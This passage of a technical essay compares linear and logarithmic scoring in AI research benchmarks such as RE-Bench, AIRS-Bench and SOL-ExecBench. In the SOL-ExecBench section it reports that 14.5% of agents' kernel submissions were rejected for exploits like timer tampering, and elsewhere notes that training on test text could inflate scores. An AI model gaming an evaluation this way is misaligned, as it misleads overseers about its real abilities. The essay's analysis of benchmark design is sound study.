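| Starting value ÷ reference value | Linear score at the largest gap | Log score there | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 2.9 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 6.9 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 14.5 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The largest gap is approximately ln r / 8, which is accurate to within about 0.03 for ratios up to 15. Benchmark designers can use this approximation to judge whether the choice of scale matters enough to consider. At a ratio of 1.1 the choice makes little difference, at least for results that fall short of the reference.

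In RE-Bench, the logarithm matters most on the scrambled-embedding task, where the ratio is 6.9. An agent that lowers the loss from 10.5 to 5, when the reference reaches 2.8, would score 0.71 on a linear scale and 0.49 on the log scale. The logarithm matters least on the restricted language model task, where the ratio is 2. An agent that lowers the loss there from 7.64 to 6 would score 0.54 on a linear scale and 0.45 on the log scale.

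Once an agent beats the reference solution, the gap between its linear and log scores has no maximum. Even on the restricted language model, an agent that reached a loss of 3.5 would score 1.36 on the linear scale and 1.64 on the log scale.

### Fraction of speedup recovered

The choice between logarithmic and linear scales matters little over a narrow range, as a benchmark built on the NanoGPT speedrun shows. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turns 19 of the contest's early records into tasks. The agent receives the training script of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. In some versions it also gets hints, such as pseudocode for the human contestant's change.

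The score is the *fraction of speedup recovered*:

FSR = (t_start − t_agent) / (t_start − t_next)

Here t_start is the training time of the starting record, t_next is the time of the next record, and t_agent is the time the agent achieves. Despite its name, this score is linear, because it measures the share of the time saved rather than the share of the speedup. In the first task, the starting record is 45 minutes and the next record is 31.4 minutes. An agent that reached 38.2 minutes would have an FSR of 0.50 and a log score of 0.46.

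That is one of the widest ranges in the benchmark. By the contest's official times, each record was between 1.02 and 1.47 times as fast as the one before, with a median of 1.08. Between the fixed points, the linear and log scores can therefore differ by at most 0.05 on the widest task and 0.01 on the median task.

The scores also stay close when an agent beats the human record by a small amount. On the step from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes, one setup with OpenAI's o3-mini averaged an FSR of 1.42. The equivalent log score would be 1.43.

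The choice of scale would matter a great deal if a single task covered the whole period, in which training time fell from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes, a ratio of 15.3. The first improvement saved 13.6 minutes and the last saved 3.5 seconds, so the first would earn about 230 times as much credit as the last on a linear scale and 18 times as much on a log scale. In the benchmark, the two earn the same credit because each is a separate task with a maximum score of about 1.

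Dividing a long history into separate tasks gives late gains more credit than a logarithm does, but the tasks still aren't equally hard. Zhao and colleagues found that agents generally recovered less of the speedup on later records, and attribute this to the more complex changes those records required.

When the range is narrow, random variation in training time can change the score substantially on either scale. If the whole range is 3.5 seconds, a variation of 1 second moves the score by 0.28. Averaging repeated runs helps more than changing the scale.

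The agents did poorly. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speedup on average, and the best setup with hints, which used o3-mini, recovered 46%. The models were from early 2025, and Prime Intellect's agents have since beaten the human baseline on another track of the contest.

### Steady agents and erratic agents

On a single task, the choice of scale cannot change which of two results is better, because a lower runtime gets a higher score on both scales. It can change the order of agents only when their scores are averages over several runs or tasks.

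Two hypothetical agents each work on the fine-tuning script many times. The steady agent cuts the runtime to 160 seconds in every run. The erratic agent fails to reduce the runtime in three quarters of its runs and cuts it to 20 seconds in the other quarter.

| Agent | Results | Mean linear score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 160 s every time | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Erratic | 272 s in three runs of four, 20 s in the fourth | 0.35 | 0.61 |

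The steady agent wins on the linear scale and the erratic agent wins on the log scale.

On the linear scale, the erratic agent could not catch up even if its one good program had a runtime of zero, which would earn 1.53, or 0.38 when averaged over four runs. To catch up, it would have to succeed in at least 41% of its runs, the same percentage by which the steady agent cut runtime.

On the log scale, a large enough speedup can make up for any failure rate below 100%. An agent that succeeds once in four attempts needs a speedup of 1.7 to the fourth power, or 8.4×, to match the steady agent's 1.7×, which means a runtime of about 33 seconds. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts needs 1.7 to the tenth power, or about 200×.

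An inconsistent agent benefits from log scoring even if it never beats the reference. Suppose one agent always reaches 183 seconds, while another matches the reference's 94 seconds half the time and otherwise fails to improve the script. Both average 0.50 on the linear scale, but on the log scale the consistent agent averages 0.37 and the inconsistent one 0.50. The log score is a convex function of the linear score, so by Jensen's inequality, an agent whose results vary will have a higher mean log score than an agent with the same mean linear score whose results never vary.

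Real agents can be erratic in this way. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly matched o3-mini on mean FSR, but its interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results, was close to zero. It sometimes produced large improvements, but it also wrote far more programs that crashed. On those narrow tasks, a log scale would have made little difference, and how good the model looked depended on the kind of average. On a task with a ratio like that of the scrambled embeddings, the scale would matter as well.

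Some evaluators keep only an agent's best run, which favors erratic agents on either scale. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the agent gets 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. The evaluators made 24 runs, repeatedly drew random samples of 16, and took the highest score in each sample. They averaged the scores only for the task of predicting training settings, because the agent cannot see which attempt was best on that task.

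Under this procedure, an agent that succeeds in a quarter of its runs has at least one success in about 99% of the samples. An agent that succeeds in only one of its 24 runs has a success in about half of them. The erratic agent from the table would nearly always get credit for its 20-second program, which scores 1.42 on the linear scale and 2.46 on the log scale. The steady agent would score 0.63 on the linear scale and 0.50 on the log scale, because its other 15 attempts add nothing. Both scales now put the erratic agent first, but its lead is two and a half times as large on the log scale.

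The size of the lead matters once evaluators average over tasks. Google DeepMind left out the chatbot and Rust tasks because they need internet access. Neither is scored with a logarithm, so log scoring applies to four of the five remaining tasks, compared with four of seven in the full benchmark.

Google DeepMind compares the average with an alert threshold meant to flag models that may be close to automating AI research. It reports an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro but still below the threshold. If the 1.27 covers the same five tasks, about 0.07 of it comes from scoring the 47-second script on a log scale instead of a linear one.

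## Choosing the floor inside the logarithm

METR subtracts a floor of 1.5 on RE-Bench's two loss tasks but nothing on the two runtime tasks. Runtimes can often fall a long way toward zero, but the loss on ordinary text cannot, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model. If two words are equally likely to come next, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, whichever word the writer chose. The average of these unavoidable losses over a body of text is its *irreducible loss*. A model can get below it only by luck or by memorizing the text.

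Programs also have a minimum runtime above zero. It is usually unknown, but it is often so far below the runtimes being compared that subtracting it changes the scores little. Suppose the 272-second fine-tuning script could never run in less than 10 seconds. Using that minimum as the floor instead of zero would lower the score of an agent that reaches 160 seconds from 0.50 to 0.49. If the minimum were 40 seconds, that agent would score 0.45, and the score for the 47-second result would rise from 1.65 to 2.40. Zero is therefore a convenient floor for runtime while programs are far from the limits of the hardware, but it becomes a poor choice as they get close.

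### The embedding-repair task with different floors

In RE-Bench's task of repairing a model with scrambled embeddings, the loss on web text starts at 10.5 and the reference solution reaches 2.8. With a floor f, the log score is:

score = ln((10.5 − f)/(loss − f)) / ln((10.5 − f)/(2.8 − f))

With METR's floor of 1.5, an agent that reaches a loss of 4 cuts the excess loss from 9 to 2.5, a factor of 3.6. The reference cuts it from 9 to 1.3, a factor of 6.92. The agent's score is ln 3.6 / ln 6.92, or 0.66. The table compares this score with the scores from two other floors and with the linear score.

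| Loss | Linear score | Log score, floor 0 | Log score, floor 1.5 | Log score, floor 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 (starting solution) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 2.8 (reference solution) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.59 |
| 2.05 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 2.17 |

Taking the logarithm of the raw loss gives too little credit for late gains, as in the earlier example with a lowest possible loss of 2. If the irreducible loss here is 1.5, halving the excess loss three times earns 0.36 each time with a floor of 1.5, but 0.42, 0.36 and then 0.27 with a floor of 0.

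The floor determines how strongly the scale favors late gains. Raising it moves every score further from the linear score, while a floor far below zero would give almost exactly the linear score.

The choice of floor matters most for the best results. Raising the floor from 0 to 2.0 changes the score by 0.12 for a loss of 4 and by 0.41 for a loss of 2.2. A rough guess at the floor is good enough if every agent falls short of the reference, but not if some beat it by a wide margin.

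### Where a floor comes from

Some metrics have a best possible value by definition, such as 100% for accuracy or 0 for prediction error. This value is a safe floor because no result can be better, but it may be unreachable. *AI4AI-Bench* uses such values even for text, with an optimum of 0 for loss and 1 for perplexity. On a task where agents remove weights from a language model, reducing perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 lowers the loss from 3.98 to 2.79, which counts as 30% of the distance to the optimum. If the irreducible loss of that text were 1.5, the same gain would be 48% of the distance.

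For loss, the usual alternative is to estimate the floor from a scaling law. Researchers fit the power law described earlier to the losses of models of increasing size and take its constant E as the floor. This extrapolates from a limited range to infinite compute, and a high E with a steep power law can fit the measured losses nearly as well as a low E with a shallow one.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured how far equally good fits can diverge. On synthetic data, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible were extrapolated to 300 times the scale of the training runs. Their predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four sets of real training runs, curves that fit at least as well as the one from the standard method differed by factors of 14 to 146. A curve this poorly determined at large scale does not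 precisely determine E, the loss at which it levels off, although these factors measure disagreement about compute and are not direct error bars on E.

Published error bars can also be too small. The standard fitting method comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate its estimates in *Chinchilla Scaling* and concluded that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500.

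Uncertainty about the floor makes it unclear how far apart two models are on a log scale. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from public models to an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had 0.682. With the extrapolated floor, Kimi's excess loss is about half of DeepSeek's. With a floor of zero, it is only 6% lower. With a floor of 0.638, Kimi's excess loss would be zero.

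Some researchers use the best result so far as the floor. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) normally estimates the irreducible loss from a fitted curve. When the available models don't vary enough to fit one, it uses the lowest loss achieved instead. This is a bad choice for a log score because the next record would be below the floor, though it may be reasonable for describing existing models.

Researchers can also try to estimate the unpredictability of language directly, by measuring how much easier text becomes to predict with more of the preceding text. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), such estimates converge extremely slowly as the amount of text grows.

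The floor also depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, the units a model predicts, which are usually words or parts of words. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits limiting losses for several existing models. For the model OLMo, the limit is 2.20 per token on Wikipedia, 2.40 on general web text and 3.28 on poetry. On the same web text, the model DCLM has a higher limit per token than OLMo, 2.70, but a slightly lower one per character because its tokens are longer. A floor of 1.5 per token therefore can't be reused for a different text or a different way of splitting it.

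The fitted limits are also specific to particular models, and a better model could go below them. A task designer could instead set the floor at the irreducible loss of web text, which applies to any model, but an agent repairing one small model in a few hours will probably stop improving well above it. If so, a score with a floor of 1.5 understates how hard it is to make gains near that practical limit.

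### When a result reaches or passes the floor

As the loss approaches the floor, the log score grows without limit. On the embedding task, losses of 1.6, 1.51, and 1.501 would score 2.33, 3.52, and 4.71. Each tenfold cut in the excess loss adds 1.19, even when the loss barely changes. The score is infinite at exactly 1.5, and below that it is undefined because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

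A loss below 1.5 would mean either that METR had set the floor too high or that something was wrong with the result, such as the agent having trained the model on the test text. A grader should find out which before assigning a score, since automatically giving such results the maximum would reward any cheating.

If the floor was too high, the designers have to lower it and recalculate every earlier score on the task. Lowering the floor from 1.5 to 1.0 would raise the score for a loss of 4 from 0.66 to 0.69 and reduce the score for a loss of 2.2 from 1.32 to 1.24.

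A floor that is too low gives somewhat too little credit for late gains, but one that is too high can produce enormous scores or no score at all. Designers who are unsure should therefore choose a value toward the low end of the plausible range.

### AIRS-Bench and the march of nines

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, a benchmark led by researchers at Meta, write their logarithm of the distance to the optimum as:

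φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − optimum|

Here s is the raw metric. The absolute value lets the same formula handle accuracy, where the optimum is 1, and prediction error, where it is 0. The minus sign gives higher values to results closer to the optimum. Lupidi and colleagues call this the "march of 9s", a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized for the growing effort needed to raise a system's reliability from 90% to 99%, then 99.9% and so on.

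They use the logarithmic score so that equal steps on the scale match an intuitive sense of progress, and they regard each tenfold cut in the distance to the optimum as equally significant. They describe the linear score as simple and easy to interpret, but warn that it can misrepresent progress when the remaining gap is very small. They base this reasoning on intuition and do not measure how much work each step takes.

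The experiments covered 14 agents, each combining a language model with a program that directs its work. Each run lasted 24 hours on one GPU, with at least ten runs per task. A run without a valid submission scored 0. Lupidi and colleagues report an average log score of 0.24 over all runs. They also give each task's average on both the log scale and the linear scale (the identity transformation). The unweighted mean of the 20 task averages is 0.21 on the log scale and 0.33 on the linear scale.

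The table shows tasks where the scale mattered a lot and others where it hardly mattered. Rank 1 is the task with the highest average score.

| Task | Log score | Rank | Linear score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentence pairs (SICK) | 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 | 6 |
| Predict the spatial extent of molecules (QM9) | 0.32 | 5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Predict a molecular property (ZINC) | 0.28 | 10 | 0.54 | 5 |
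| Forecast web traffic | 0.07 | 16 | 0.37 | 9 |
| Solve math word problems (SVAMP) | 0.01 | 18 | 0.03 | 18 |
| Write programs (APPS) | 0.00 | 20 | 0.00 | 20 |

On the linear scale, the four easiest tasks all involve predicting molecular properties from the QM9 dataset, with averages of 0.55 to 0.68. On the log scale, the same four average 0.28 to 0.34, and two tasks on sentence pairs are the easiest. The four hardest tasks are the same on both scales, in the same order.

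The differences are probably large because a score of 0 corresponds to the worst run by any agent. A prediction error has no upper limit, so one terrible run can put the zero point very far from the optimum. Suppose the best published error is 1, an agent's error is 2 and the worst run's error is 10. The agent scores 0.89 on the linear scale and 0.70 on the log scale. If the worst run's error were 100 instead, the same agent would score 0.99 and 0.85. Both scores rise, but the linear score is now so close to 1 that it barely reflects that the agent's error is twice the best published one.

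Some of the optima are also unattainable. One task asks for forecasts of rideshare data and sets the optimum at zero error, but nobody can forecast passengers' behavior exactly. The best published error was 1.185, and one agent reached 1.153. That is a 2.7% reduction if error is measured from zero. If the lowest achievable error were 1.0, the agent would have removed 17% of the avoidable error. Another task is to predict the star rating from the text of a Yelp review, and customers who write similar reviews sometimes give different ratings. On tasks like these, the march of nines has the same defect as the logarithm of a raw loss.

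### Noise near the optimum

The main objection to scoring accuracy this way is that the last few "nines" depend on very few test items. On a test of 1,000 items, going from 990 correct to 999 raises the score as much as going from 900 to 990, even though it takes 9 more correct answers rather than 90.

Chance affects a log score more as the error rate falls, because the score depends on the proportional change in errors. If a model gets 10% of items wrong on average, the number of errors on a 1,000-item test typically varies by about 9.5 around 100, or roughly 10%. If it gets 1% wrong, the number varies by about 3 around 10, or roughly 30%. At 0.1%, it varies by about 1 around 1, or 100%. This proportional uncertainty grows tenfold even though the uncertainty in the accuracy itself shrinks from about 0.95 percentage points to 0.1.

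On a 1,000-item test, a model that gets 0.1% of items wrong on average will make no errors 37% of the time, and its log score will then be infinite. A model that makes three times as many errors will still get at least 999 items right about 20% of the time.

The improvement from 990 to 999 is still probably real. If two equally good models took separate tests and made 11 errors between them, a given one of them would make at most one of those errors less than 1% of the time. But the size of the improvement can't be established from the test. The log score counts both this step and the one from 900 to 990 as tenfold improvements, but a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two error rates runs from about 1.4 to over 400 for this step, and from roughly 5 to 20 for the earlier one.

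Wrong labels are a separate problem, and a larger sample from the same source doesn't fix them. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 answers in the key are wrong. A model that is always right then gets 995 marks. A model with 990 marks has 5 real mistakes left, and fixing them all cuts its measured errors from 10 to 5, which earns 0.30 on the log₁₀ scale. To reach 999, a model would have to reproduce four of the five wrong answers, which would earn another 0.70, more than twice the credit for fixing all 5 real mistakes.

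Defenders of the log scale have several replies.

One option is to use a bigger test. Estimating an error rate to within about 10% requires about 100 errors. At 99.9% accuracy, that takes 100,000 items, which is feasible for an automatically checked task but expensive if experts write the questions.

Another option is to add a small constant to the number of errors before taking the logarithm. If the constant is 5, going from 990 to 999 correct out of 1,000 raises the score 47% as much as going from 900 to 990, and a perfect result gets a finite score. This is equivalent to moving the optimum to 1,005 correct out of 1,000.

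If some labels are wrong, designers can have experts recheck a sample of the answer key and move the optimum to the score a perfect model would get, which is 995 in this example. This correction moves the floor closer to the best results and makes their scores more sensitive to chance, while the added constant moves the floor away from them. Fixing or removing the mislabeled items avoids this conflict.

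Designers can also keep the log scale and report a confidence interval with each score. I think this is the minimum for any log score based on fewer than about 20 errors. Switching to a linear score would make the noise less visible but would not add any information about whether a model's error rate is 1% or 0.1%. How much that difference matters depends on what the model is for.

In AIRS-Bench, the objection applies mostly to future agents. The SVAMP task has 300 test items, and the best published accuracy is 94.2%, or about 17 errors. Chance can matter with so few errors, but the agents' average score of 0.01 is far from that level.

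### Hardware limits for GPU kernels

For programs that run on a GPU, engineers can calculate a floor for the runtime. A chip can do only so many arithmetic operations per second and move only so many bytes per second to and from its main memory. A program that needs a certain number of each can't finish faster than the slower of the two allows:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

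SOL stands for "speed of light", the engineers' name for this limit. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on it at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models, and in each the agent has to write a fast kernel for NVIDIA's B200 chip. One example multiplies two matrices and adds a third. Moving the required 126 megabytes or so takes about 0.016 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second, but the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the limit is 0.06 milliseconds.

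The benchmark's score is:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

T_k is the runtime of the agent's kernel and T_b is the runtime of a baseline that NVIDIA's own agents had already optimized. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and very slow kernels approach 0. Incorrect kernels score 0 however fast they are.

The formula contains no logarithm, but it also gives more credit for gains near the limit. The next table compares the score with two logarithmic measures of progress, using a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50. One counts how many times the kernel has halved the runtime, which is a log scale with a floor of zero. The other counts how many times it has halved the gap between the runtime and the limit.

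| Runtime | SOL score | Halvings of runtime | Halvings of excess runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µs (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 75 µs | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 60 µs | 0.83 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 55 µs | 0.91 | 0.86 | 3.32 |
| 51 µs | 0.98 | 0.97 | 5.64 |
| 50 µs (limit) | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |

Saving a microsecond near the limit raises the SOL score four times as much as saving one near the baseline. On the log scale with a floor of zero, it raises the score twice as much. On the log scale with the hardware limit as its floor, the gain from each microsecond saved grows without bound as the runtime approaches the limit. The SOL score avoids infinite credit because each halving of the excess runtime adds less than the one before, starting with 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09.

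This score behaves much more like a linear score than a logarithmic one. Lin and colleagues compared it with the share of the possible time savings that a kernel achieves, a linear score with the hardware limit as its reference, and found a correlation of 0.98. They present this as validation, but both numbers come from the same runtimes and the same limit, so the correlation is weak evidence that the credit matches the difficulty.

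*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that calculates the limit and reports that no program measured ran faster than its limit. The limit depends on assumptions about memory. For single operations in another set of kernels, the average possible speedup over ordinary PyTorch code was 4.3× assuming unlimited fast on-chip memory, but 1.9× assuming its real size.

For a kernel that takes 60 microseconds against a baseline of 100, these two ratios put the limit at 23 or 53 microseconds. The SOL score would then be 0.68 or 0.87. A logarithm of the excess runtime would be more sensitive to the limit, giving 1.1 or 2.7 halvings. A logarithm with a floor of zero would be the same in both cases.

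Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, point out that the calculated limit can be unreachable if it ignores the size of on-chip memory, and beatable if it ignores lower-precision arithmetic or inputs that are mostly zeros. SOLAR accounts for the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so a kernel that exploits repeated values could legitimately run faster than the limit.

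Lin and colleagues treat any such result as a reason to check both the limit and the kernel. Cheating is a real possibility, since they rejected 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for exploits such as tampering with the timer. In the example above, the unmodified formula would give a 40-microsecond kernel a score of 1.25.

The SOL score has a different weakness when the limit is far below the baseline. It gives little credit for further improvements to a kernel that is already much faster than the baseline. Suppose a perfect kernel would be 38 times as fast as the baseline, which is the average for the benchmark's low-precision problems. A 10× speedup scores 0.93, although the kernel still takes 3.8 times as long as the limit. Doubling the kernel's speed adds only 0.05. A log score with a floor of zero, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the limit is 1, would rise from 0.63 to 0.82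 for the same doubling.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that was first on three of the benchmark's four leaderboards on November 11, 2026, with mean SOL scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91. Because the SOL score flattens out at high speedups, the team instead rewarded its agents with the geometric mean of the speedups for most of the run. The geometric mean ranks kernels exactly as an average of logarithms with a floor of zero would. Late in the run, the team switched to ranking candidates by its own calculation of the SOL score, capped at 1 for each input size.

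## How the scale changes averages, task weights and rankings

The geometric mean of speedups and the mean SOL score can rank the same two GPU kernels in opposite orders because each kernel has several runtimes, one for each input size. If each kernel had a single runtime, both measures would rank the faster one first. The choice of scale affects rankings only when scores are averaged, and the size of the effect depends on which values are averaged.

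### What no scale can change

The logarithm is an *increasing* transformation, meaning that a larger input gives a larger output. Like any such transformation, it keeps the results on a single task in the same order.

Any summary that depends only on this order is equally safe. The best run is the same on every increasing scale, and so is the median run when the number of runs is odd. The share of runs that at least double the speed also stays the same.

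Some rankings by average score are also the same on both scales. Suppose two agents each make ten runs on a task, and each agent's runs are sorted from fastest to slowest. If agent A's fastest run beats agent B's fastest, A's second-fastest beats B's second-fastest, and so on down to the slowest, then A has the higher mean score on every scale that gives faster runs higher scores. Statisticians call this condition *first-order stochastic dominance*. Linear and log averages can rank the agents differently only if the two lists cross, for example because B has both the fastest run and the slowest one. Similarly, an agent that is faster on every task leads on both scales.

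### Seconds per run or runs per hour

A benchmark can record a program's speed as a runtime or as a throughput, such as runs per hour. These are the same measurement, but they give different linear scores.

For the fine-tuning script, the geometric midpoint between the starting and reference runtimes is √(272 × 94), or 159.9 seconds.

| Raw metric | Starting solution | Midpoint | Reference solution | Linear score | Log score |
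|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per run | 272 | 159.9 | 94 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Runs per hour | 13.2 | 22.5 | 38.3 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The log score stays at 0.50 because the logarithm of 1/x is minus the logarithm of x, and the minus signs cancel in the formula. The linear score changes because equal changes in runtime produce unequal changes in throughput. Halving the runtime from 272 seconds to 136 saves 136 seconds and adds 13.2 runs per hour. Halving it again saves only 68 seconds but adds 26.5 runs per hour. A linear score therefore gives more credit to early gains when it is based on runtime and to later gains when it is based on throughput.

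At the geometric midpoint, the two linear scores add up to 1, and the gap between them grows as the reference gets faster. If the reference is 100 times as fast as the starting solution, one score is 0.91 and the other is 0.09. A designer who chooses a linear score has to decide which of the two is fair, and may do so by accident when choosing the unit. Switching between accuracy and error rate, by contrast, changes the log score but not the linear one.

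### Two agents and three means

Suppose agent A reduces the script's runtime to 160 seconds in every run. Agent B reduces it to 60 seconds in half of its runs and fails to improve it in the other half. If each agent's runs are sorted by runtime and plotted, the two curves cross, because B has both the fastest and the slowest runs.

As with the steady and erratic agents earlier, the leader depends on the scale. B's good runs score 1.19 on the linear scale and 1.42 on the log scale, and its failures score 0. Its mean is therefore 0.60 on the linear scale, below A's 0.63, and 0.71 on the log scale, above A's 0.50.

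This disagreement is an old one in computer engineering, where people argue about which mean to use for speedups. There are three candidates:

- The *arithmetic mean* adds the speedups and divides by how many there are.
- The *geometric mean* multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and undoing the logarithm at the end.
- The *harmonic mean* averages the reciprocals of the speedups and takes the reciprocal of the result.

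B's speedups are 4.53× and 1×, and A's are always 1.70×.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear score (runtime) | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Harmonic mean speedup | 1.70× | 1.64× | A |
| Mean log score | 0.50 | 0.71 | B |
| Geometric mean speedup | 1.70× | 2.13× | B |
| Mean linear score (throughput) | 0.37 | 0.93 | B |
| Arithmetic mean speedup | 1.70× | 2.77× | B |

On a single task, each mean always ranks agents the same way as the score in the row above it. For the harmonic mean, Liu and colleagues state the link as an identity:

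harmonic mean speedup = 1 / (1 − mean runtime saving)

Agent A saves 41% of the runtime, so its harmonic mean speedup is 1/(1 − 0.41), or 1.70×. Agent B saves 78% in half the cases and nothing in the rest, for a mean saving of 39%, so its harmonic mean speedup is 1/(1 − 0.39), or 1.64×. Ranking agents by harmonic mean speedup therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean saving, provided the benchmark counts failed and slower programs as 1×.

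The means differ in how much a good run can make up for a bad one. B would tie with A if its good runs took 48 seconds under the harmonic mean, 94 seconds under the geometric mean and 113 seconds under the arithmetic mean. Linear and log scores therefore rank A and B differently when B's good runs take between 48 and 94 seconds.

### The dispute over means

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for averaging normalized benchmark results, which are results divided by those of a baseline machine. They warned that using the arithmetic mean for such results leads to mistaken conclusions.

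With an arithmetic mean, the conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. In an example from *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), the arithmetic mean makes a new system look 2.6 times as fast as the old one, but swapping their roles makes the old one look 2.6 times as fast as the new one. This can happen with only two programs. If the new system is five times as fast on one and five times as slow on the other, the mean of 5 and 0.2 is 2.6 whichever system is the baseline. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so it treats the systems as equally fast.

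Smith (1988) replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that consistency is not enough. Smith treats the time a computer takes to finish a given amount of work as the ultimate measure of its performance, so a good summary has to agree with the total time. The example is three computers running two programs of 100 million arithmetic operations each. The means in the table are in millions of operations per second.

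| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean puts Computer 1 far ahead, although it takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 to finish both programs. The geometric mean ties Computers 1 and 2, because Computer 1 is ten times as fast on the first program and Computer 2 is ten times as fast on the second. But Computer 1 saves only 9 seconds on the first program, while Computer 2 saves 900 on the second. Only the harmonic mean ranks the computers in the same order as their total time.

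Smith also uses one of Fleming and Wallace's tables to argue against the geometric mean. The table gives the times of three processors on two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the work. Processor Y takes 10 and 80 units of time. It is the slowest of the three by weighted arithmetic mean (38) but the fastest by weighted geometric mean (23.0). Smith grants that the geometric mean gives the same answer for every baseline, but calls it "consistently wrong".

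The argument has continued, and *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) extended it to leaderboards for language models. In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) reviews positions taken between 1967 and 2024 and recommends the geometric mean when relative changes matter most. When absolute changes matter most, Nematallah recommends the arithmetic mean for quantities that rise in proportion to what one cares about, and the harmonic mean for quantities that fall as it rises. For example, someone who measures speed but cares about seconds saved would use the harmonic mean.

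By this rule, Smith is right about a fixed workload, and Fleming and Wallace are right about a collection of unrelated programs. One standard suite includes a program that runs for 503 seconds and another that runs for 113. Adding up the seconds would give the longer program about 4.5 times the weight, but as Nematallah points out, its longer runtime doesn't make it 4.5 times as important.

Linear scores avoid this problem, but Smith's argument does not support how they do it, because they normalize each task before averaging and Smith says to compute the total before normalizing. Halving the runtime of a 10-second program adds as much to the mean saving as halving that of a 10-hour program. The mean saving equals the fraction of total time saved only if every starting program takes equally long, or if someone runs the shorter ones more often so that each takes up the same total time.

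The three means also differ in how much one exceptional result affects them. If an agent makes one of two programs ten times as fast and leaves the other alone, the arithmetic mean speedup is 5.5×, the geometric mean is 3.2× and the harmonic mean is 1.8×. If it makes one of ten programs infinitely fast and leaves the rest alone, the harmonic mean rises only from 1× to 1.11×. The geometric mean is already above 1.11× when that one program is four times as fast, and it keeps rising as the program gets faster.

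### DSEffi-Bench: larger gaps in almost the same order

The choice of scale sometimes changes the scores a great deal while barely changing the ranking. In *DSEffi-Bench*, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 language models on 1,000 data-science programming problems from Stack Overflow. For each problem, they timed the models' correct solutions and one by a human expert, then scored the slowest of these 0 and the fastest 1.

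The scoring method came from an earlier benchmark, Mercury, which used a linear scale. Gong and colleagues switched to a log scale because the slowest solution took 14.5 times as long as the fastest on the median problem, and at least 522 times as long on a tenth of the problems.

With such wide ranges, nearly every reasonable solution gets a high linear score. The median score was 0.93 on the linear scale and 0.74 on the log scale, and 46.6% of correct solutions scored above 0.95 on the linear scale. The next table shows how the width of a problem's range affects the scores of three solutions.

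| Time compared with the fastest solution | Linear score, range 14.5× | Log score, range 14.5× | Linear score, range 522× | Log score, range 522× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 2 times | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 10 times | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

On a problem with a range of 522×, a solution can take 27 times as long as the fastest and still score 0.95 on the linear scale. As on AIRS-Bench, a single very bad result makes all the others look almost equally good.

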